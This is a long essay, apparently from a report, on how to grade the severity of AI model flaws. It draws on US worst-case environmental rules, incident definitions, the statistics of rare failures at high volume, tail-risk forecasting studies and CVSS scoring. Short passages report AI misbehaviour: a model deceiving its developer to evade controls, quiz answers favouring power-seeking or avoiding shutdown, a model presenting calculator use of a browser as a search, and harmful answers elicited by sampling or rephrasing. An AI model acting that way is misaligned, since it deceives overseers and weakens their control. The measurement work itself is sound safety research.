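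By then the Council was already looking for a limit, and in August 1983 it proposed guidance that would let agencies skip impacts of extremely low probability. Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 rules as the Council's general counsel, replied that this would defeat the rules' purpose. He argued that nobody would build a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, so worst-case analysis is useful precisely when the catastrophe is improbable. He recalled that nuclear regulators had long treated the gravest class of reactor accident as too improbable to happen, until Three Mile Island. He also thought the requirement placed little burden on agencies, which wrote impact statements for fewer than 500 projects a year. Few of those projects needed a worst-case analysis, and fewer than five published court decisions in four years had involved the requirement.

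The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the proposal and asked the public whether the trigger should be a threshold of severity, probability or scientific credibility. Most of the 161 responses criticized the worst-case requirement. Many complained that the inquiry had no natural end, since "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, an expert on how people perceive risk, told the Council that the requirement had no visible connection with the disciplines that study uncertainty, and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Council added that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time and money on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.

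### What replaced it in 1986

The Council settled on scientific credibility. Under the new rule, an agency that could not obtain the missing information had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts using generally accepted scientific methods. It had to consider all "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, including improbable catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture and stayed within the "rule of reason". Under that doctrine, courts excuse agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

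| | 1978 rule | 1983 proposal, withdrawn | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency analyses | The worst case | The worst case, if it passes a probability threshold | Reasonably foreseeable impacts |
| Improbable catastrophes | Included | Excluded if extremely improbable | Included if credible scientific evidence supports them |
| Statement of probability | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |

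Under the 1986 rule, an agency could rely on theory instead of a record of past disasters if scientists generally accepted the approach. It had to report responsible opposing views as well as its own. The rule therefore met much of Yost's objection to a threshold of probability. The supertanker would probably still have qualified, but the herbicides would not have if the Bureau was right about the data.

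Some defenders of the old rule told the Council on Environmental Quality that the change would weaken environmental protection. They suggested that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because they did not want to admit the harm their own programmes could do. One commenter disputed the premise of the reform and argued that no appeals court had ever required a worst-case analysis without scientific support. The Council answered only that it considered the requirement flawed in any case. It also declined to make agencies state how probable each impact was, though it encouraged them to do so when they had reliable data. This was a step backwards for anyone who wants to rank dangers, because scientifically credible catastrophes are hard to put in order without some idea of their likelihood.

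### The Supreme Court and the current law

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the new rule. The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than 50%. A lower court held that the Service had to analyse the worst case if it could not make a reasoned assessment, on the grounds that the 1978 rule had only written down what earlier judges required. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding that earlier judges had expected agencies to describe uncertain impacts, but that neither they nor Congress had required worst-case analysis. The Court added that the 1978 rule may well have been a permissible application of NEPA, so the decision leaves open whether worst-case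 analysis is a good idea.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) introduced a limit that has little to do with probability. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight participating justices voted to reverse, although three joined only in the result.

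The five-justice majority held that an agency need not analyse the effects of a separate project just because that project is foreseeable or would not happen without the one under review. The separate project breaks the chain of causes, especially when the agency has no authority over it. The railway's own indirect effects may still count, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. The agency largely decides where to stop, and courts should accept any reasonable and "manageable line".

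A model developer might use this reasoning to treat each customer's product as a separate project, which would exclude the hospital's letters from the grade however likely the harm. But a developer can repair its model, whereas the railway board had no power to regulate oil wells. Other agencies had authority over the wells and refineries, while a hospital may be unable to examine the model it has bought. The dropped "not" is also more like the run-off than the oil well, because the error passes directly from the model into the letter. Software security has to draw a similar boundary between a component and the systems around it, and has its own rule for where an attack's impact ends.

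Neither the 1978 rule nor the 1986 rule is in force today. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding rules. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then removed all of those rules, effective 11 April, and its final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed the removal on 8 January. NEPA still applies, and each agency must now amend its own procedures or write new ones, according to The Clark Group's *The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) Adopts Interim Rule to Rescind Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Council cited the president's instructions and doubts about its legal authority, so the repeal is not evidence that the 1986 test worked badly.

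### "Directly or indirectly"

The official definitions of AI incidents contain no test as detailed as the one from 1986. Both the OECD definition in Perset and Aranda and the EU's AI Act use the phrase "directly or indirectly", which allows causal chains of any length, including those that run through other people's decisions. Any injury is enough under the OECD definition, while the EU's requires a grave outcome such as a death.

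The OECD wording is looser still for hazards. The incident a hazard could lead to may itself come about indirectly, so only the word "plausibly" limits the chain. California's law on frontier models avoids the problem for one kind of event, because nobody has to trace a path from that event to an injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

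The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Like the evidence rule, this calls for some evidence of causation, but only for the link as a whole, so the provider need not document each step.

On 26 September 2025, the European Commission announced draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents (*AI Act*, 2025). It planned to apply a final version from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The draft considers when a malfunction causes an incident indirectly, but only for high-risk systems. Freshfields, another law firm, notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 30* that the draft does not address the separate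 duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The guidance could therefore cover a hospital product without helping the developer of the model inside it interpret "indirectly".

Standard Intelligence's unofficial guide, *Serious incident reporting*, gives an example similar to the discharge letter, in which an AI system produces a wrong medical analysis, a physician relies on it, and the patient is harmed. The guide treats this as an indirect serious incident because the system's output was a contributing factor, even though the physician made the final decision. In *Seven County*, by contrast, the later choices of drillers and refiners broke the chain. The broad European reading is reasonable for reporting, because the harm has already happened and so the chain was clearly possible. A panel that grades potential harm has no such proof, and with the same reading it could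 keep adding steps indefinitely.

### Separate ratings for direct and indirect harm

A grader can also avoid choosing a single cut-off by recording near and distant harm separately. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does this for reports in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the tracker's three severity ratings. *Direct* severity is for harm that the record ties directly to the incident, *indirect* severity is for secondary or mediated harm, and *inferred* severity is for anything further that the description of the incident implies. The tracker gives all three ratings for each of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, so each incident has 30 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

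Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker's June 2026 data. For each kind of harm, they calculated a score that rises as the ratings shift towards the severe end. The indirect scores were lower than the direct ones for eight of the ten kinds of harm, equal for one, and slightly higher only for harm to democracy. They would be higher if longer chains of causes pushed severity up. The inferred scores were higher than the direct scores for nine kinds and equal for the tenth. Most of the differences were small. Physical harm scored 0.273 for direct severity, 0.261 for indirect and 0.277 for inferred. Financial harm moved the most, from 0.306 for direct to 0.368 for inferred, which took it from fourth place to first.

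So in these records, inference raises severity more than documented secondary harm does. However, the incidents are real events, and their ratings do not estimate the worst outcome each could credibly have led to. Raters could also disagree about whether a harm is direct or indirect. One might call the death from the discharge letter direct because the patient took the drug the letter recommended, while another might call it indirect because a doctor had to prescribe it.

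A panel could use the same layout for flaws. For the "not" missing from a film review, it would record minimal direct severity and list the fatal discharge letter in the inferred column. The misspelling and the wrong date would get the same inferred grade, so that column would still be saturated, but it would no longer overwrite the other two columns. The panel would then have to decide how much weight to give the inferred column when the developer chooses what to repair first.

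## How the number of uses changes what is credible

A cut-off on the causal chain deals with one error at a time. A panel also has to consider how many errors there will be, because an outcome that is very unlikely in any single use can happen regularly when people use a model a trillion times a year. Ordinary flaws can therefore receive the top grade even if everyone agrees on what counts as a cause.

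Let p be the chance that one use leads to a particular outcome, and N the number of uses. If the uses are independent, so that the result of one doesn't alter the odds for the next, the chance that none of them leads to the outcome is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an outcome has probability p on each use, the expected, or average, number of occurrences in N uses is pN. This nearly equals the chance of at least one occurrence while pN is far below one. If p is one in a million, a thousand uses give 0.001 expected occurrences and a 0.1% chance of at least one. A million uses give one expected occurrence, but a 63% chance of at least one.

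A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would average one harmful output a day but produce none on more than one day in three. It is easy to confuse that average with a certainty of at least one harmful output every day, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in a footnote about a model with these numbers.

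Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models that developers had trained to refuse such questions. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

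The failure rate *p* also depends on what the panel counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates from tests by the number of queries (*pN*) to get the expected number of incidents, and repeats the calculation for several definitions of failure.

### The FAA's floor at AI volumes

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), Order 8040.4C, sets common rules for hazards that affect more than one branch of the agency. It lets analysts ignore any effect with a probability below 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. The sentence that sets this floor gives no unit, but the order's likelihood scale is per flight hour. The order converts likelihoods into calendar time by assuming about 10 million flight hours a year.

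At 10⁷ flight hours a year, an effect exactly at the floor of 10⁻¹¹ per hour would be expected 10⁷ × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Large US airlines actually flew about 18 million hours a year between 2009 and 2018, according to the order's data, which shortens the interval to about 5,600 years. At either volume, the floor excludes only effects that nobody now working in aviation should expect to see.

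A service that handles a trillion requests a year would produce ten such events annually if analysts applied the same floor to each request. That volume is close to published figures for ChatGPT. TechRound reports that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, or over 912 billion a year, repeating a figure that OpenAI confirmed in July 2025. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing guide, says that OpenAI has not published a newer one.

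The current number is probably higher. According to CTV News, OpenAI's products passed a billion active users in the summer of 2026, up from 900 million weekly users in February. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time.

| Exposure | Number of uses | Expected events at p = 10⁻¹¹ | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of flying, as the FAA assumes | 10 million hours | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
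| Thirty years of the same flying | 300 million hours | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT for one year, at the 2025 rate | 912 billion prompts | 9.1 | 99.99% |
| Round-number AI service for one year | 1 trillion requests | 10 | 99.995% |

The count of ChatGPT prompts also excludes use of the products that other companies build on a model, such as the hospital's letter-writing tool. Those products reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Developers report API traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models process, instead of requests. OpenAI's API handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute in April 2026, according to ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. Google's API handled nearly 32 billion a minute in October, 40% more than three months earlier, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

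Google's figure comes to about 17 quadrillion tokens a year. That would be over eight trillion requests if the average request used 2,000 tokens, or about 840 billion if it used 20,000. The conversion is very rough because long documents and agents use many more tokens than short questions, but a trillion requests a year looks like a reasonable estimate for a large provider.

Comparing requests with flight hours shows only that a floor depends on its unit of exposure. If the FAA had applied 10⁻¹¹ to each flight minute instead of each flight hour, it would have allowed an event about every 170 years rather than every 10,000. The comparison doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than flying, or that the FAA chose its floor badly, because the two units carry different risks. An hour of airline flying puts everyone on board at some risk of death, while a request to shorten a poem puts nobody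 at risk.

The FAA tells analysts to choose the unit carefully. Landing gear collapses when an aircraft lands too hard, so the risk depends on the number of landings. One aircraft may fly for 12 hours between landings while another lands 12 times an hour. A rate per flight hour would give both the same risk, although the second lands 144 times as often.

Requests are a poor unit for the dropped "not" for the same reason. A better unit would be summaries that contain an important "not" and that somebody acts on without checking. There are far fewer than a trillion of these, and counting them requires evidence of how often each kind of use occurs.

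### How severe the worst use becomes

More uses also make the worst event more severe. Suppose each use causes a random loss, and let S(x) be the chance that a loss exceeds x. Among N uses, we expect N × S(x) losses above x, so we expect one loss above the level where S(x) = 1/N. How fast this level rises with N depends on the shape of the tail of the loss distribution.

If losses follow an *exponential* distribution with mean μ, the chance of a loss greater than x is e^(−x/μ), which shrinks very quickly as x grows. Setting this chance equal to 1/N gives x = μ ln N.

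People often model disaster losses with a *Pareto* distribution, in which the chance of a loss exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss. The *tail index* α determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Setting the chance equal to 1/N gives x = m × N^(1/α).

The table sets μ and m at $1.

| Number of uses | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 | Pareto, α = 1 |
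|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $14 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| 1 trillion | $28 | $1 million | $1 trillion |

Going from a million uses to a trillion doubles the worst expected loss in the exponential case, multiplies it by a thousand when α is 2, and multiplies it by a million when α is 1. If only one use in a million causes any loss, a trillion uses produce a million losses, so the first row applies instead of the second. That is far less alarming, but when α is 1 the worst loss is still a million times the smallest.

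A short record of incidents is not enough to identify the right curve, because the curves differ most in losses too rare to have happened yet. If the tail is exponential, a panel that has seen losses of up to $14 might reasonably expect $28 next year. If the tail is Pareto, the panel can infer very little about the worst case from the same record.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated points on such a curve for a mild harm, answers that waste computing power by running on far too long. The method starts with random prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the longest answers, searches for similar prompts with even longer answers, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth, three rounds reach answers with a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results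 depend on the artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often ordinary users would see such answers.

Real losses have a ceiling. Suppose a product uses the invented model to pay invoices, and the bank refuses any payment above $10,000. The worst expected loss reaches that ceiling after 10,000 uses if α = 1 and after 100 million if α = 2. Further uses cannot make the worst payment larger, but they increase the number of payments at the limit. In a trillion uses, about 100 million payments would hit the limit if α = 1, and 10,000 if α = 2. The ceiling also makes the average loss finite, at about $10 when α = 1. Without the ceiling, that distribution has no finite average, so nobody could calculate an expected total loss.

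A ceiling on harm lowers a severity grade only if it is below the threshold for the top grade. The world's population caps deaths at around eight billion, but the top grade on Saeri and colleagues' scale starts at a million. A payment limit can be low enough to lower the grade for a single event, but it does not cap the total when one flaw causes thousands of losses at once, as in the example of the 30,000 firms that each paid a wrongful fee.

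### When the same flaw strikes many users

Copies of a model have the same weights, so one fault can affect all of them at once. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N then gives the wrong answer, because it applies only when failures in different uses are independent.

Suppose a developer releases a new version of the invented model. There is a 1% chance that training has damaged its handling of "not". If so, the model drops the word from one summary in 100. Otherwise, the model never drops it. Before the release, the chance that any given summary will be missing a "not" is therefore 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

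The expected number of errors in a million summaries is 100, since the formula pN holds whether or not the uses are independent. If errors are independent, at least one is practically certain, and the total will almost always be between 70 and 130. With the shared flaw, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of about 10,000.

When errors share a cause, harm is less likely to occur at all but much larger if it does. If one such error in 100 killed somebody, a panel that treated the errors as independent would expect about one death and miss the 1% chance of about a hundred deaths. For flaws like this, the number of chances the developer takes is closer to the number of versions it releases than to the number of requests. The number of requests affects how much harm a bad version does before somebody notices.

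Real models probably fall between the two extremes. They choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed one day and fail the next, which makes results somewhat independent. But *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that failures follow systematic patterns rather than being spread evenly over inputs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that conversation history and the state of the service can also make results depend on one another. Agents are a particular problem because they carry memory from one task to the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves them out for that reason, since its calculations assume independent tasks.

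The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the harmful questions, with no attempt at trickery. For one question about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. The lower figure is very uncertain, since the 10,000 answers they drew as a check were too few to confirm anything so rare. Still, a single chance per use can hide very large differences between uses. If users choose their wording independently, the formula still works, because it needs only the average chance. The differences matter when thousands of hospitals send every letter through the same template, because one unlucky phrase would affect them all.

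The FAA also treats flight hours as independent trials but allows its offices to adjust a risk level for failures with a common cause. An AI panel would need that adjustment for almost every flaw it grades.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Testing alone cannot show that an outcome is rare enough to ignore. If a model passes T independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate p is about 3/T, which comes from solving (1 − p)^T = 0.05. A million failure-free tests are therefore consistent with up to about three failures per million uses, or 7,500 a day at ChatGPT's published volume. A developer would need about 300 billion failure-free tests to show that the rate is below the FAA's floor.

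In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate instead. They measure the chance that each prompt in a small test set elicits an unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour may still have a small chance of doing so. They then look at how this probability rises towards the riskiest prompts.

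In a hypothetical example, the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a serious problem, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the prompts are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the chance is about 10⁻² for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. Developers could then use a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast a serious problem that didn't occur during the test.

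Jones and colleagues extrapolate using a straight line. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. Extreme value theory predicts that the top end of this plot will be roughly straight for many distributions, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They calculate the chance of at least one bad output among n prompts with different probabilities as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which generalizes the earlier formula.

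For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a fixed harmful answer to each prompt. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the method used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because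 they make a model look safe.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a business adapts a model to its product, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under them. Some answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choices in a quiz may not match what it does elsewhere.

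These are good results for such small samples, but they cover at most three orders of magnitude, and the range from 1,000 test prompts to 912 billion real ones spans almost nine. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. A rising line also eventually predicts a prompt that elicits the behaviour nearly every time, so almost any behaviour would count as credible at a large enough volume. That prediction may hold for only some behaviours. The method also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, although people find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it.

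Jones and colleagues relied mostly on the probability of one fixed answer because drawing thousands of answers for each prompt took too much compute. Angell and colleagues later found a way to use 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model so that it misbehaved more often, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the change, which requires access to the model's weights. They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the worst case in the other 70%, with good accuracy, though this hardly tests extrapolation to larger volumes.

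*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score probability estimates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The smallest of these probabilities is still 100 times the FAA's floor. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes an attempt to train agents whose worst behaviour in deployment is easier to forecast from a few tasks.

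*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested forecasts against real traffic. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates after release, analysing about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. This is much better than Jones and colleagues' predictions, but the behaviours were also much more common.

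Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 when estimating how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most such errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers could reduce.

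Simulating conversations can miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If ChatGPT's daily prompts made up 250 million conversations, the same failure would happen an average of 25 times a day.

All of these studies forecast what a model will write or do, so a panel would still have to estimate how often that leads to harm. Jones and colleagues' method would suit the dropped "not" fairly well, since a developer could measure the chance of losing the word in each of 1,000 documents and extrapolate to a larger number. The result would be the chance of an error in the riskiest documents, and that error is only the first of the steps that lead to a patient's death.

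### Thresholds per use, per deployment and per year

A panel that wants to exclude improbable outcomes has to decide what its probability threshold applies to. Suppose the model drops a crucial "not" from one discharge letter in 10,000, and one such error in 10,000 kills a patient, as in the first version of the causal chain. The chance of death is then 10⁻⁸ per letter. Suppose also that each hospital writes 20,000 letters a year and that the errors are independent. These figures are invented, as are the thresholds in the table, except for the FAA's floor.

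| Threshold | With 50 hospitals | With 5,000 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Per use: ignore chances below 10⁻¹¹ per letter | 10⁻⁸, so death is credible | 10⁻⁸, so death is credible |
| Per deployment: ignore chances below 1% in 30 years at one hospital | 0.6%, so death is not credible | 0.6%, so death is not credible |
| Per year, all uses together: ignore chances below 5% a year | 1%, so death is not credible | 63%, so death is credible |

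A threshold per use does not change as the model becomes more popular. This suits bounded grading, in which adding ordinary uses must not push every flaw to the top grade. But a flaw just below the threshold would get the same treatment whether it killed one person a century or one a week. The threshold is also sensible only if its unit is, because a developer could make a risk look smaller by measuring it per token instead of per letter the model writes.

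A threshold per deployment matches how a hospital thinks about its own safety, and adding more deployments doesn't change which outcomes count as credible. Its weakness is that each of 5,000 hospitals could correctly call the death too unlikely to consider while one patient a year died across all of them.

Only the yearly threshold for all uses together reflects the number of deaths. But it breaks the second condition of bounded grading, because new customers alone can make an outcome credible. If a model became a hundred times more popular, one flaw after another would reach the top grade, although no individual patient would be in more danger. This is partly right for deciding what to repair first, since repairing a popular model prevents more deaths, but it would be unfair to the more popular model when comparing the safety of two models.

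Lowering the threshold per use to offset the volume would make it too low to confirm by testing. At 912 billion requests a year, the threshold would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶ per request to keep expected events to one in 10,000 years, the rate the FAA's floor implies. To confirm that a flaw's probability was below that threshold, a developer would need around 30,000 years of ChatGPT's traffic without a failure.

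A panel can avoid choosing a single threshold if it records the numbers as well as the grade. The FAA does something similar when it plots severity and likelihood on separate axes. For the dropped "not" at 5,000 hospitals, the entry would be "death, 10⁻⁸ per letter, about one a year." If the misspelled drug name had a 10⁻¹¹ chance per letter of causing death, its entry would be "death, 10⁻¹¹ per letter, about one in 1,000 years." Both flaws have the same worst outcome, but the developer would know which to repair first. Filling in either entry requires knowing how many of the model's trillion requests are discharge letters.

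## How software security grades a component with unknown uses

Programmers have been grading flaws in code with unknown uses for about twenty years. Much of that code is in *libraries*, packages that other programmers build into their own products. A library that reads image files may run inside a phone, a bank's website and a hospital scanner, and its maintainers may never learn that the scanner uses it. The developer of a general-purpose model is in much the same position, but library maintainers have an established method for grading flaws.

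Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a *vulnerability* (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, maintains the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023.

### One score for the library, another for each product

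Under version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the organisation that maintains the software normally gives each vulnerability a *base score*. This combines how easily an attacker could exploit the vulnerability with the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The analyst assumes the reasonable worst case across the environments where the software runs. Each organisation that uses the software can then rescore the vulnerability for its own circumstances, taking account of its safeguards, how much it depends on the system, and whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw.

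Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), an analyst scores a library for the reasonable worst case, because the analyst often cannot know how other programs use it. Where possible, the analyst also states the assumptions behind the score. FIRST's example is a library that converts images. Many programs would plausibly accept images from strangers over the internet and pass them to the library unchecked, so the analyst assumes an attack over a network. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, the analyst assumes high ones.

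Every product that contains the library then needs its own score. A product that opens only files already on the computer is harder to attack, so its analyst changes that part of the rating. A product that never calls the faulty code scores zero because an attacker can't reach the flaw. The library keeps its original score. FIRST does require the highest score when a vulnerability has several base scores, for example on different operating systems, and an analyst publishes only one.

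The word "reasonable" excludes less than the FAA's "credible". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* uses it to mean a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits how people typically deploy and attack the software, rather than the worst case anyone can imagine. There is no time limit or minimum probability. Analysts must also assume whatever configuration the attack needs, so an unusual setting does not lower the base score. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 made an exception for unreasonable configurations, such as one with security features deliberately turned off. The matching sentence in the version 4.0 specification does not include this exception.

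The scores come from expert comparisons. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of ratings, which FIRST sorted into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups for severity, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups by the Elo method, which chess federations use to rank players. Five members of the committee responsible for CVSS then marked where they thought each grade should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. A score of 8 therefore means that experts would generally consider a vulnerability worse than one scored 4, but it doesn't mean twice the harm.

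### Where the impact of an attack stops

FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. It gives two examples in which an attacker obtains an administrator's password. In the first, a stranger gets the password by sending a simple request to a web server. The analyst doesn't know whether the stranger has anywhere to log in with it, so the analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality. In the second, someone with an ordinary account on a computer gets that computer's administrator password. This person can log out and log back in as the administrator, so the analyst also counts the damage an administrator could do.

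FIRST gives the first theft 8.8 and the second 8.5. The first scores higher despite its smaller impact because anyone on the internet could attempt it. (The coded ratings that FIRST prints for the first theft record a loss of availability instead of confidentiality, which appears to be a slip.)

This resembles the rule that requires evidence for every link in a causal chain. The analyst doesn't need to estimate any probabilities, and someone with better information can extend the chain. For example, a company that knows its administrator login page is open to the internet could include a takeover when it does its own scoring of the first theft.

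FIRST also keeps other flaws out of a vulnerability's score. Suppose one flaw gives strangers limited access to a computer, and another lets anyone with that access take full control. The analyst scores each flaw separately and may publish a third score for the combination, which reflects the first flaw's ease of access and the second's heavy damage. The score can also leave out effects on users. If an attack crashes a web server, the analyst counts the server's loss of availability but does not count the people who can no longer reach the website as another damaged system.

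The base score leaves out injuries to people. An organisation that uses the software can add them when it rescores a flaw, if somebody would predictably suffer a major injury or worse. The software's maker may flag a danger to people, but the flag does not change the score. The maintainers of an image library therefore never have to decide whether a flaw in the library could kill a patient in a scanner. This is probably one of the main reasons base scores do not all end up at the top of the scale. A panel that grades AI errors by the worst harm to people has no such protection.

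### Blank fields count as the worst case

Missing information raises a CVSS score. If an organisation leaves the threat rating blank, the calculation treats the vulnerability as if attackers already exploit it, even though FIRST estimates that only 3 to 5% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. If the organisation does not rate how much it depends on the system, the calculation uses the highest rating. FIRST acknowledges concerns that many base scores are too high and offers the threat rating as a remedy.

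A worked example from FIRST shows how far a score can fall. The vulnerability in it lets an attacker take complete control of a device over a network. Each row adds one piece of information to the rows above it.

| What the organisation takes into account | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the base score | 9.3 |
| A firewall blocks access from the wider internet | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system recognises the attack | 7.7 |
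| The device is available only at certain times | 7.7 |
| Only administrators have access | 7.3 |
| Attackers have only a proof of concept | 6.4 |

The score in FIRST's example falls to 0.1 with further safeguards and no known exploit. Like the FAA, FIRST recommends confirming that a safeguard works before relying on it.

This second round of scoring requires staff and good records, and many organisations have neither. Software makers and public databases typically publish only the base score. Mayuresh Dani, a manager at the security company Qualys, predicted in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* that organisations without enough staff would leave the other fields unused and rely on the supplier's score. A pessimistic default is sensible for a single vulnerability about which little is known, but if organisations leave the fields blank for every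 vulnerability, the scores all move towards the top of the scale and give little help in deciding what to fix first.

### The dispute over curl

curl is a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at more than 20 billion. The project grades its own vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and does not publish CVSS scores. US government bodies have therefore added them, first the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and more recently the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

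The results have often differed. Stenberg (2023), in *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels*, describes a memory flaw that the project graded medium, partly because an attacker would have very little time to exploit it. NVD scored it 9.8 (critical).

The best-known case, from December 2024, is a flaw that could make curl send the password for one website to another. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-11053*, this happens only if the user keeps logins in a particular kind of file, curl follows a redirect from the first site to the second, and the file contains an incomplete entry that matches the second site. The curl project graded the flaw low, but CISA scored it 9.1.

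Security websites soon reported a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg (2024) reports in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* that he objected publicly at 15:01 on Sunday 15 December and proposed a score of 5.3 (medium) at 15:42. By 18:13 CISA had lowered the score to 3.4 (low), although nobody had learned anything new about the flaw. The correction spread slowly. An advisory record in the database at cert.dk (2024), last modified on 31 January 2025, still had the ratings that produce 9.1.

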